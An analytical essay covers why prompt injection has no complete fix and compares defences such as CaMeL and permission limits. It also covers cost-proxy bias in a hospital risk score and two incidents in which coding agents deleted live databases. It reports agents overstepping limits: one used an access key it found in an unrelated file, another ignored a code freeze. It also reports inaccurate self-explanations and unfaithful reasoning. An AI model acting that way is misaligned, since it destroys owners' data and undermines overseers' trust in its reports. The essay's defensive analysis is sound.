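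Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a mathematical reason for this difficulty. Imagine a detector that examines a model's internal numbers for a piece of text and guesses whether the text came from a trusted source. If half the examples are trusted, the lowest possible error rate is:

error rate = (1 − TV)/2

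Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the internal numbers for trusted text differ from those for untrusted text. It is 1 if the two never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. At 0.98, even the best possible detector is wrong 1% of the time, and an attacker can keep looking for text it misclassifies.

Pant and colleagues conclude that this kind of model can't guarantee perfect protection by itself. Their argument is weaker than the word "theorem" suggests. A word such as "send" starts out as the same numbers wherever it appears, but the model then adjusts those numbers to the context, and Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the adjusted numbers for trusted and untrusted text overlap. They also argue that training can cover only some of the endless ways to write an attack. That is a good reason not to promise perfect protection, but it doesn't provide an estimate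 of how often attacks will succeed.

### The NCSC's warning

On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, had noticed that many web security specialists assumed the two problems were alike. He calls the comparison dangerous because it can lead people to choose the wrong defences. Although SQL injection has a complete fix, prompt injection may never have one.

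David C describes three common approaches: detecting attacks, training models to give the real instructions priority, and marking which text is data. All three try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model doesn't enforce. Some make attacks harder, and David C recommends using them for that purpose. But he advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always reword an instruction, and against trusting any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that filters that looked strong in their developers' tests failed when testers designed attacks against them.

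The article is less convincing when it attributes the missing boundary to next-token prediction, because a model that ignores a malicious email also works by predicting the next token. The relevant fact is that nothing in the model enforces a boundary. The article also gives no example of a team that chose a bad defence because of the comparison, although *StruQ* shows that the comparison has shaped research.

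David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. Designers should assume that the model will be tricked and limit the damage with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. One rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. If a stranger can't send email from the owner's account, a model reading the stranger's message shouldn't be able to either.

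The article also recommends logging what the system does, because attackers usually need several attempts, and the failed ones may be visible. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, it may need to do the job without a language model. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Safer methods became standard only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

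### Two remedies for an email assistant

The two ways of thinking lead to different designs for an assistant that can read and send email.

| | Remedy modelled on SQL injection | Limiting what the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The right format and training will keep the model from obeying text in an email | Some email will eventually get the model to obey |
| Change | Mark the email as data, filter it, and train the model to ignore instructions in it | Use ordinary software to remove the power to send before the model reads outside email |
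| If the model obeys a malicious email | The assistant sends the tax documents | The model requests the email, and the software refuses |
| Price | The owner keeps automatic replies but also the risk | The owner has to send or approve each reply |

A developer can use both, but only the second design still protects the documents when the model fails.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs about the second design. Dongol compares an assistant with an imaginary version that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in outside text. If an attacker can learn something from the real assistant that no message could get from the imaginary one, prompt injection has caused a leak.

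Dongol proves that injection cannot cause such a leak if, when the assistant first reads untrusted text, software permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could use. If the software withdraws the sending tool only after the assistant has read the email, an attack can succeed in between.

The proof applies only if the assistant's plan is fixed before it reads anything untrusted, each successful attack triggers only a single action, and the attacker cannot observe exactly when messages go out. It also covers only leaks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a different harm in a test of the company's browser agent. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

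Removing the assistant's power to send would have prevented that, but the assistant could then no longer answer any email. Asking the owner for approval is a compromise, and Dongol shows that its safety depends on what the owner approves. If approval allows the next message to go out, whatever it says, an injected instruction can use it to send private data, and the owner's real reply is then blocked. If the owner approves the exact wording, the software will block anything else.

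### The belief that someone can patch it

The hope for a parameterised prompt is part of a wider belief that an AI failure is a bug someone can find and patch. Experience with ordinary software makes this belief reasonable. If a bank's website rounds payments incorrectly, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it, and add a test to catch the error if it returns.

A language model's tendency to obey instructions in strangers' emails comes from billions of weights that training adjusted together, not from any line of its code. Developers can train the model further, but afterwards they know only that it resists the attacks they tried.

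OpenAI trains its browser agent this way. It built an automated attacker to search for attacks that worked, then trained the agent to resist them. The company reports progress but says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may consist of the same one repeated.

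Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, show the limits of a model's own resistance to prompt injection. In tests of the model as a coding agent, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The single-attempt figure therefore understates the risk to a company whose assistant reads email, because an attacker can send a hundred messages.

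Some people who warn against treating AI failures as patchable bugs overstate how much AI differs from ordinary software. They claim that nearly all of an AI system's bad behaviour comes from its training data, that nobody can trace the causes of that behaviour or guarantee the system's safety, and that bugs in ordinary software, by contrast, stay fixed.

Training data alone doesn't explain the leaked tax documents. If a developer removes the assistant's ability to send data, the leak stops, even though the model and its training haven't changed. Engineers can also trace some failures precisely and fix them, as Thinking Machines Lab did when a model gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero.

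Another counterexample comes from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations. Instructions hidden in a file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to send secret keys to an attacker. Anthropic had required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but had mistakenly included one in the list of commands that could run without it. A programmer can correct that list like any other software bug, even though the model might still obey the next malicious file.

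The contrast also makes ordinary software look more secure than it is. SQL injection had a reliable fix but still caused years of break-ins, because programmers had to apply the fix site by site. Nobody can guarantee how a model will respond to every possible email, but Dongol's proof shows that a developer can sometimes guarantee that the surrounding system will not take certain actions, provided the proof's conditions hold.

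### Separation outside the model

The best defence of the SQL comparison is that a boundary is needed, even though the comparison puts it in the wrong place. Google DeepMind's 2025 design, CaMeL, builds the boundary outside the model. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

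One language model sees only the owner's request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there. Ordinary software runs the program, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the email to find the address. A malicious email can't add a step, because the first model wrote all the steps without seeing it.

The email could still cause the second model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The DeepMind researchers pointed out this weakness in an earlier two-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of information came from. Before sending anything, the software identifies the address as coming from an untrusted email and checks it against the owner's rules. If the address is unknown, the software can ask the owner.

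This is close to a parameterised query, with the program as the command and the address as the value that fills the gap. Parameterised queries also have a similar remaining weakness. They look up any username a visitor types, so another part of the website has to check whether the visitor may see that person's record.

Narisetty and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded.

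CaMeL has other drawbacks. Somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and owners who are constantly asked for approval may start agreeing to everything. The design also works best when the first model can plan the whole job in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The paper finds that this can work, but that performance falls when the request doesn't describe the starting point. A request such as "do whatever my manager's email asks" is harder still, because the owner wants the email to supply instructions, and separating commands from data doesn't determine which of those instructions the assistant should follow.

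Narisetty and colleagues add that researchers have mostly tested such designs on fixed sets of attacks, the same kind of testing that made the failed filters look strong. They ran a harder test on Progent, a system that checks each action against a set of rules. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to defeat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one attack template, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

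### Advice from companies and standards bodies in 2026

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) instead compares the most effective attacks to social engineering, in which a con artist talks an employee into breaking the rules. Companies know that this will sometimes work on customer service staff, so they limit the refunds that one person can give. OpenAI recommends similar limits for agents, because filters usually miss well-developed attacks. If ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party, separate software can block the transfer or show the user what would be sent.

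Comparing prompt injection to a con artist deceiving an employee leads to a better remedy than comparing it to SQL injection, but this comparison also has flaws. The Decoder, a news site, called an earlier version of it misleading. An important difference is scale, since a con artist has to persuade each employee separately, while an attack that works on one copy of a model may work on thousands of others.

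*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further than OpenAI and recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an unfamiliar program. It cites the SQL remedy as a precedent for separating instructions from data, but predicts that persistent attackers will get past any separation that depends on the model. It therefore also recommends strict limits on what agents can access and where they can send information.

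In January 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on securing agents against hijacking and other attacks (CAISI, 2026). In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, still described prompt injection as an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

On 1 May the American cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced joint guidance on AI agents with five other agencies, including the NCSC. The law firm A&O Shearman summarises the advice as building in security from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks. The text published by the Australian agency, ASD's ACSC, also includes advice to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work. Someone who only wants newsletters moved to a folder, for example, can use an ordinary mail filter, which doesn't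 follow instructions written in emails, so a malicious email can't make it send out tax documents.

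## Unequal health care blamed on unrepresentative data

In the 2010s, many American health systems ran "high-risk care management" programmes, which gave people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places were limited, so the health systems used commercial AI software to choose between patients. The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. The industry estimated that tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year.

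*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the largest of these tools, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital. The programme there automatically selected anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients in effect had to be sicker to get the same help. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure than white patients with the same scores.

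A common explanation for results like this is that the training data was unrepresentative. Training reduces a model's average error, and a small group has little effect on the average, so the model may fit the majority well and the minority badly. Only about 12% of the patients in the hospital's sample were Black, so the explanation is plausible. The remedy would be collecting more records from Black patients. Other people suspect that such a model gives patients lower scores because of their race, and would delete race from its inputs.

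Neither explanation fits this case. The software's makers had already excluded race. The model was built to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, costs that year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. If the model had learned too little about Black patients, its cost predictions for them should have been less accurate.

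### Cost as a stand-in for need

The main fault was in the model's *target* (or label), the quantity it learns to predict. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the software predicted which patients would cost the most. Cost seemed a sensible *proxy* (a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure) because sick people usually cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

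All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care they were offered.

Suppose Ann and Beth each have four chronic conditions. Ann's care costs $9,000 a year, while Beth's care costs $7,200 because she can't get time off work to see specialists. The programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. If a model predicts both costs perfectly, the programme will accept Ann and reject Beth.

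More data would not help Beth. Training the model on a million more patients like her would only make its estimate of her costs, $7,200, more precise. Removing race from the data wouldn't help either, because last year's bills already reflect that she gets less care. If each condition adds the same amount to her costs, Beth would need a fifth condition to reach $9,000 and match Ann's score. The hospital had roughly this pattern, with Black patients having one more condition than white patients with the same score.

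The same point can be written in symbols, where *R* is the risk score, *C* is cost, *H* is the number of chronic conditions, and E[...] means an average:

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white]

At each score, the two groups have about the same average cost, but Black patients are sicker. An auditor who compared only costs would have approved the tool. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that an evaluation based on cost made the tool look well calibrated across races.

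The target is the main cause, but the inputs also matter. If the model saw only Ann's and Beth's diagnoses, it couldn't tell them apart and might predict $8,100 for both. A cost target causes harm when the inputs also reveal who gets less care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits these programmes and examines how the choice of inputs matters when the target is spending.

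### What happened when the target changed

To test the effect of the prediction target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in that target. All three were trained in the same way on the same patients, without race. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model rated as highest risk.

| Target | Black share of the highest-risk group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
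|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group, although the number of Black patients in the training data stayed the same. But the model that predicted illness was worse at finding the most expensive patients.

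The software's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same patients, inputs and training method but changed the target to a combination of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. A summary published with the study in *Science* says that dropping cost as a proxy "eliminates" the bias. That is too strong, because this experiment kept cost as part of the target and some of the bias remained.

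The study's best-known figure is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers got this figure from a simulation, not a retrained model. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally healthy. The result shows how large the disparity was, but not how much a better prediction target would reduce it.

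Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. The programme referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider other information before enrolling them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, so the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%.

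The programme was partly meant to save money, so the manufacturer could defend cost as the right target. Obermeyer and colleagues agree that the choice was reasonable, and it was standard in the industry. The Society of Actuaries also compared ten leading tools by how well they predicted cost. But extra care can save only part of a patient's total bill, mainly by preventing medical crises. Even a hospital that cared only about money would therefore have had a reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs, and that target selected more Black patients.

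### When missing examples are the cause

Unrepresentative data does cause some failures. The drug company's tool described earlier underrated problems at a packaging site because it had been trained on data from a different kind of factory. Adding more reports from packaging sites to the training data would have addressed the cause.

The best-known example involves software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products in 2018 and found that they made the most errors on darker-skinned women. In a second audit, published in 2019, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that error rates for this group had fallen after companies updated their systems. A shortage of suitable photographs is a plausible cause. The correct answer for a photograph doesn't depend on how much care the person received, as a hospital bill does. *The Long Road to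 Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) says that software which struggles to detect Black people's faces was "likely" trained mostly on white people.

The audits show that the products improved, but not why. The auditors submitted photographs and recorded the answers, without access to the training data or the code. An update could have added more varied training photographs, changed the network, or done both. To separate these causes, somebody would have to retrain the network on a different mix of photographs and change nothing else. Obermeyer and colleagues could say much more about the cause in their case because they had the hospital tool's inputs, outputs and target.

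Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran this kind of experiment on seven datasets, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They removed some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data but not the test data. In separate runs, they kept everyone but changed some of the group's positive labels to negative, for example by marking a sick patient as healthy. They then compared the share of positive cases the model found in each group. If it found 90% of the sick men and 80% of the sick women, the gap would be 0.10.

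| Task and groups compared | Original data | Whole group removed | A fifth of the group's positive labels changed | All of its positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin conditions, lighter and darker skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Employment, white people and others | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

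Removing a group entirely widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of eight comparisons, income and chest X-rays. (One dataset supplied two of the eight.) Wrong labels usually did far more damage, especially when a person's group was easy to infer from the other inputs. Such inference also helps explain why deleting race or sex from a model's inputs gives little protection.

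Once a fifth of the positive labels were wrong, excluding the group from training sometimes produced a smaller gap than including it. Many of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for excluding anyone. But they show why adding more patients with the same faulty label is a poor fix.

Representation can still matter despite these results. A model can do well on a group missing from its training data when the same signs predict the same outcome in everyone, but it can't learn a sign that appears only in that group. Ceccon and colleagues also created the wrong labels artificially, whereas a real proxy such as cost can mislead in less regular ways. Still, removing every darker-skinned patient from the skin photographs used for training barely changed the gap, which is a reason not to assume that adding photographs is what fixed the commercial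 facial-analysis products.

### Whether the target counts as data

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2021 essay that bias comes from engineers' choices about the model as well as from the data. For example, engineers often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The smaller version may be nearly as accurate on average but much less accurate on unusual cases, which can include people from small groups. If both versions were trained on the same data, the data can't fully explain the difference.

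A defender of the data explanation could reply that choosing a target is a decision about data, since the target is a column in the training set. Obermeyer and colleagues would agree, since they write that developers must change the data, "specifically, the labels we give it", to fix this kind of bias, and don't need new training methods. Ceccon and colleagues also classify wrong labels as a form of data bias.

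In that broad sense, biased data did cause the hospital's problem, but the phrase "biased data" covers several faults that need different repairs. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* takes from Obermeyer's study the lesson that "the training data itself can be a source of bias". It also mentions the cost proxy, but a reader who remembers only the first part might try to recruit more Black patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* separates the repairs more clearly. Collecting more data can help if the data is the problem, but if an algorithm's assumptions are at fault, somebody needs to audit them.

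Hooker's argument is a useful warning for other systems, but it doesn't explain the hospital's failure. The researchers removed most of the measured bias without changing how the model learned. The developers had predicted cost when they wanted to know need. That is a better explanation than "biased data" or "a biased algorithm" because a developer can see from it what to change.

### Testing a proxy before using it

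*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that an algorithm can satisfy standard fairness criteria while predicting the wrong quantity, and proposes a separate test for that error. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, found a similar gap in audits of hiring tools, which focused on whether each protected group's selection rate was at least 80% of the highest group's and rarely mentioned whether the tool could identify good employees.

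A fair test of the hospital's tool requires a measure of patients' need that doesn't come from spending. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals use it, sets three conditions for such a measure. It must not depend on the training target or the inputs used to build that target. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use. It must come from outside the model's data pipeline. If the verdict on fairness depends on which measure the evaluator uses, *RISED* recommends obtaining an independent measure of need before drawing a conclusion.

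These requirements are hard to meet. A count of chronic conditions is a better measure of need than a bill, but it still depends on diagnosis. If Beth rarely sees a doctor, one of her illnesses may not be in her records, and a model that predicts diagnosed conditions would underestimate her need too. Obermeyer and colleagues partly guarded against this by also comparing laboratory results and blood pressure, though a patient has to visit a clinic to have those measured.

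*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a related problem in predicting acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers may know the outcome only for selected patients. This selection can make part of the target look predictable from the recordings even when they contain little information about it. A larger sample selected the same way would produce the same error.

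Comparing several targets early need not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a method called AEquity on the three targets from Obermeyer's experiment. The researchers used 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and report that the method could identify the least biased target. They balanced the sample by race, so a shortage of Black patients could not have caused the differences between targets. A hospital could run a similar comparison before it buys a tool.

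### What Article 10 asks of training data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for training data in systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires data sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Recital 67, in the Act's explanatory preamble, applies this standard to labels as well.

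A tool that used cost as a proxy for need could meet much of this standard. Its maker could gather accurate bills from every group in the right proportions and would find no errors to correct, because Beth's care really did cost $7,200.

Other parts of Article 10 come closer to addressing the actual fault. Makers must address their design choices and their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also look for biases that are likely to harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. An assessor could use these provisions to ask why patients' medical bills should represent their need for care.

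Whether the assessor would catch the problem depends on what the maker has to show. A maker who says the tool is meant to predict spending can truthfully say that bills measure spending. If the maker then tests for bias by comparing predicted and actual costs, the tool will look fair. Article 10 would be more reliable if it explicitly required makers to justify the target and check it against an independent measure. Ceccon and colleagues complain more generally that the law requires developers to address bias but lets them decide how.

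A European Union amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes it easier to check AI systems for bias. It moved a limited permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use AI systems as well as those that make them. Both may use such data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. Obermeyer and colleagues could not have found the disparity without knowing patients' race, even though the model didn't use it.

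The same amendment postponed Article 10, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Article 10 would apply to a hospital's risk score only if the score fell into one of these categories.

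Even then, the rules will generally cover systems already on the market only if their makers significantly change the design after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old score based on cost. If the supplier replaced cost with a better target, that might count as a significant change, and the repaired tool would have to meet requirements that had not applied to the faulty one.

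## A deleted database explained by the agent that deleted it

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the hospital's risk score by comparing its inputs, outputs and target. When an AI agent fails, people can get an explanation more quickly by asking the agent why it did what it did. The conversation, including the commands the agent ran, is usually still in its input, and the agent answers in plain language. People then report that answer as the cause.

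### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which lets customers create software by describing what they want. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr's *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

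The agent wrote that it had deleted the database because it "panicked" when queries came back empty. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported the agent's apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part". The agent also wrote, falsely, that it had destroyed every version of the database, so nobody could restore the data. SaaStr recovered its data, and Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that returned an app and its database to an earlier state, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out.

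SaaStr describes the false statement as deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. An agent that lacked this information could give the same wrong answer without intending to deceive anyone.

It is impossible to tell from the public record whether anything like panic caused the deletion, because Lemkin did not publish the full prompts or the sequence of events. According to SaaStr's own account, the biggest fault was that the app under development shared a database with the live app, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent was therefore working directly on live data.

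### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking-management software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in *staging*, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

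When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. It added, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing", but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some of them came from the chatbot.

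The confession quotes a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that keeps the history of a project's code. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, but the agent added that it was far worse than the examples in the rule. That is a fair reading of the rule, but the agent wrote it after the deletion, so it doesn't show whether the rule influenced the agent beforehand.

### Where the explanation comes from

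A model answers "why did you do that?" as it would any other question, by generating new text from its input. That input includes the agent's commands and their results, and perhaps reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. It doesn't include the calculations that made one command more probable than another, and the system doesn't keep a list of causes for the model to look up. So the model may just produce a plausible explanation from the transcript, which a different model could also do if given the same transcript.

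The training text contains many explanations people have written of their own accidents. A person who wiped a database during a freeze might well write that they panicked, so "I panicked" is a likely continuation whether or not anything like panic occurred.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database "without permission during a code and action freeze", which invited a confession. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), a thesis on real conversations in which users challenged a chatbot's errors, found that the replies tended to mirror the user's framing of the error.

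The explanations may still be true. They also depend on numbers that the network computed while processing the earlier text, so some information about the original process could reach them. Researchers have tried to measure how much of it does.

### Carrying the one

The 2025 Anthropic research that included the rhyming experiment described earlier also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out its last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15 and carry the 1.

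Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. The researchers could tell that the model's explanation was wrong only because they had looked inside the network. A correct answer with a textbook explanation would have seemed fine to anyone else.

When the researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't easily work out, it also sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that left no trace in its internals. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hinted answer.

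### Planted hints

The steps a reasoning model writes before it answers might be a better record than an explanation written afterwards. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested how accurate these steps are by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model answers B, but switches to D when a note says that an expert favours D. The note probably changed the answer, so an accurate account of the reasoning should mention it. In their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts.

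Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights and found that they acknowledged hints more often. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what it was in the earlier test.

This doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 had become more candid, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company serving the model may have updated it. Measured rates also depend heavily on the marking method, and a second method applied to the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6%. Rates varied by type of hint too, with models acknowledging a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, an expert's opinion 53.9%, and a claim about their own previous answer 35.5%.

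The most useful result for anyone reviewing an incident is that the acknowledgement appears much more often in the reasoning text than in the final answer. A keyword search found it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are short and nobody asked the models to explain how they reached them. Either way, a reviewer who reads only the agent's closing message will miss much of what the reasoning text contains.

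*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might draw the model's attention to an option, which the model then supports with reasons that do affect its choice. An explanation that left out the hint would be incomplete but not invented. On this view, the low percentages overstate how often the written reasoning is invented.

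### Injected thoughts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) applied the logic of the intervention test to self-knowledge. If a model's report depends on its internal state, changing that state should change the report. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as "dust", then added that pattern to the network's activity while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

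At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so the successes weren't lucky guesses. In one failed trial with "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Even in the successful trials, Lindsey could confirm only the detection and the concept. The model's descriptions of how the thought felt may have been embellishment.

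Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles a confession. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the conversation as though the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model described it as an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activity, the model described the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, which is a real, if limited, form of self-knowledge. The experiment also shows that a model can claim to have intended something that someone else put there.

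Research from 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether models can describe themselves accurately. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that leading models predicted their own behaviour better than peer models could, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) points out that a model can pass many injection tests by detecting only that something is abnormal. Lindsey's 20% figure is less open to this objection because the model also had to name the concept. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically behaved in everyday tasks, and their answers only partly matched what they did.

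*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed. None of these experiments tested an agent's explanation of why it had deleted a database, so they can't establish how often such an explanation would be right. They do show that a fluent and specific explanation can be wrong.

People can also be wrong about why they acted as they did. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. In one, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, then said its quality was better. Accident investigators still rightly interview the people involved, but they also check the instrument readings.

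### What each explanation leads people to change

If the agent panicked, the obvious fix is to change what people write to it. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke used the Replit case to argue that users shouldn't force a model to admit its mistakes. Someone who thinks the agent was disobedient would instead write stricter instructions. Examining the agent's permissions leads to different fixes.

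| Explanation | Remedy | Result if the agent still sends a delete command |
|---|---|---|
| It panicked | Calmer instructions | The live data disappears |
| It ignored the rules | Stricter instructions and more warnings | The live data disappears |
| It could write to the live database | A separate database for development | Only the development copy disappears |
| One command could destroy everything | Approvals, delayed deletion and backups stored elsewhere | Someone can refuse the command or restore the data |

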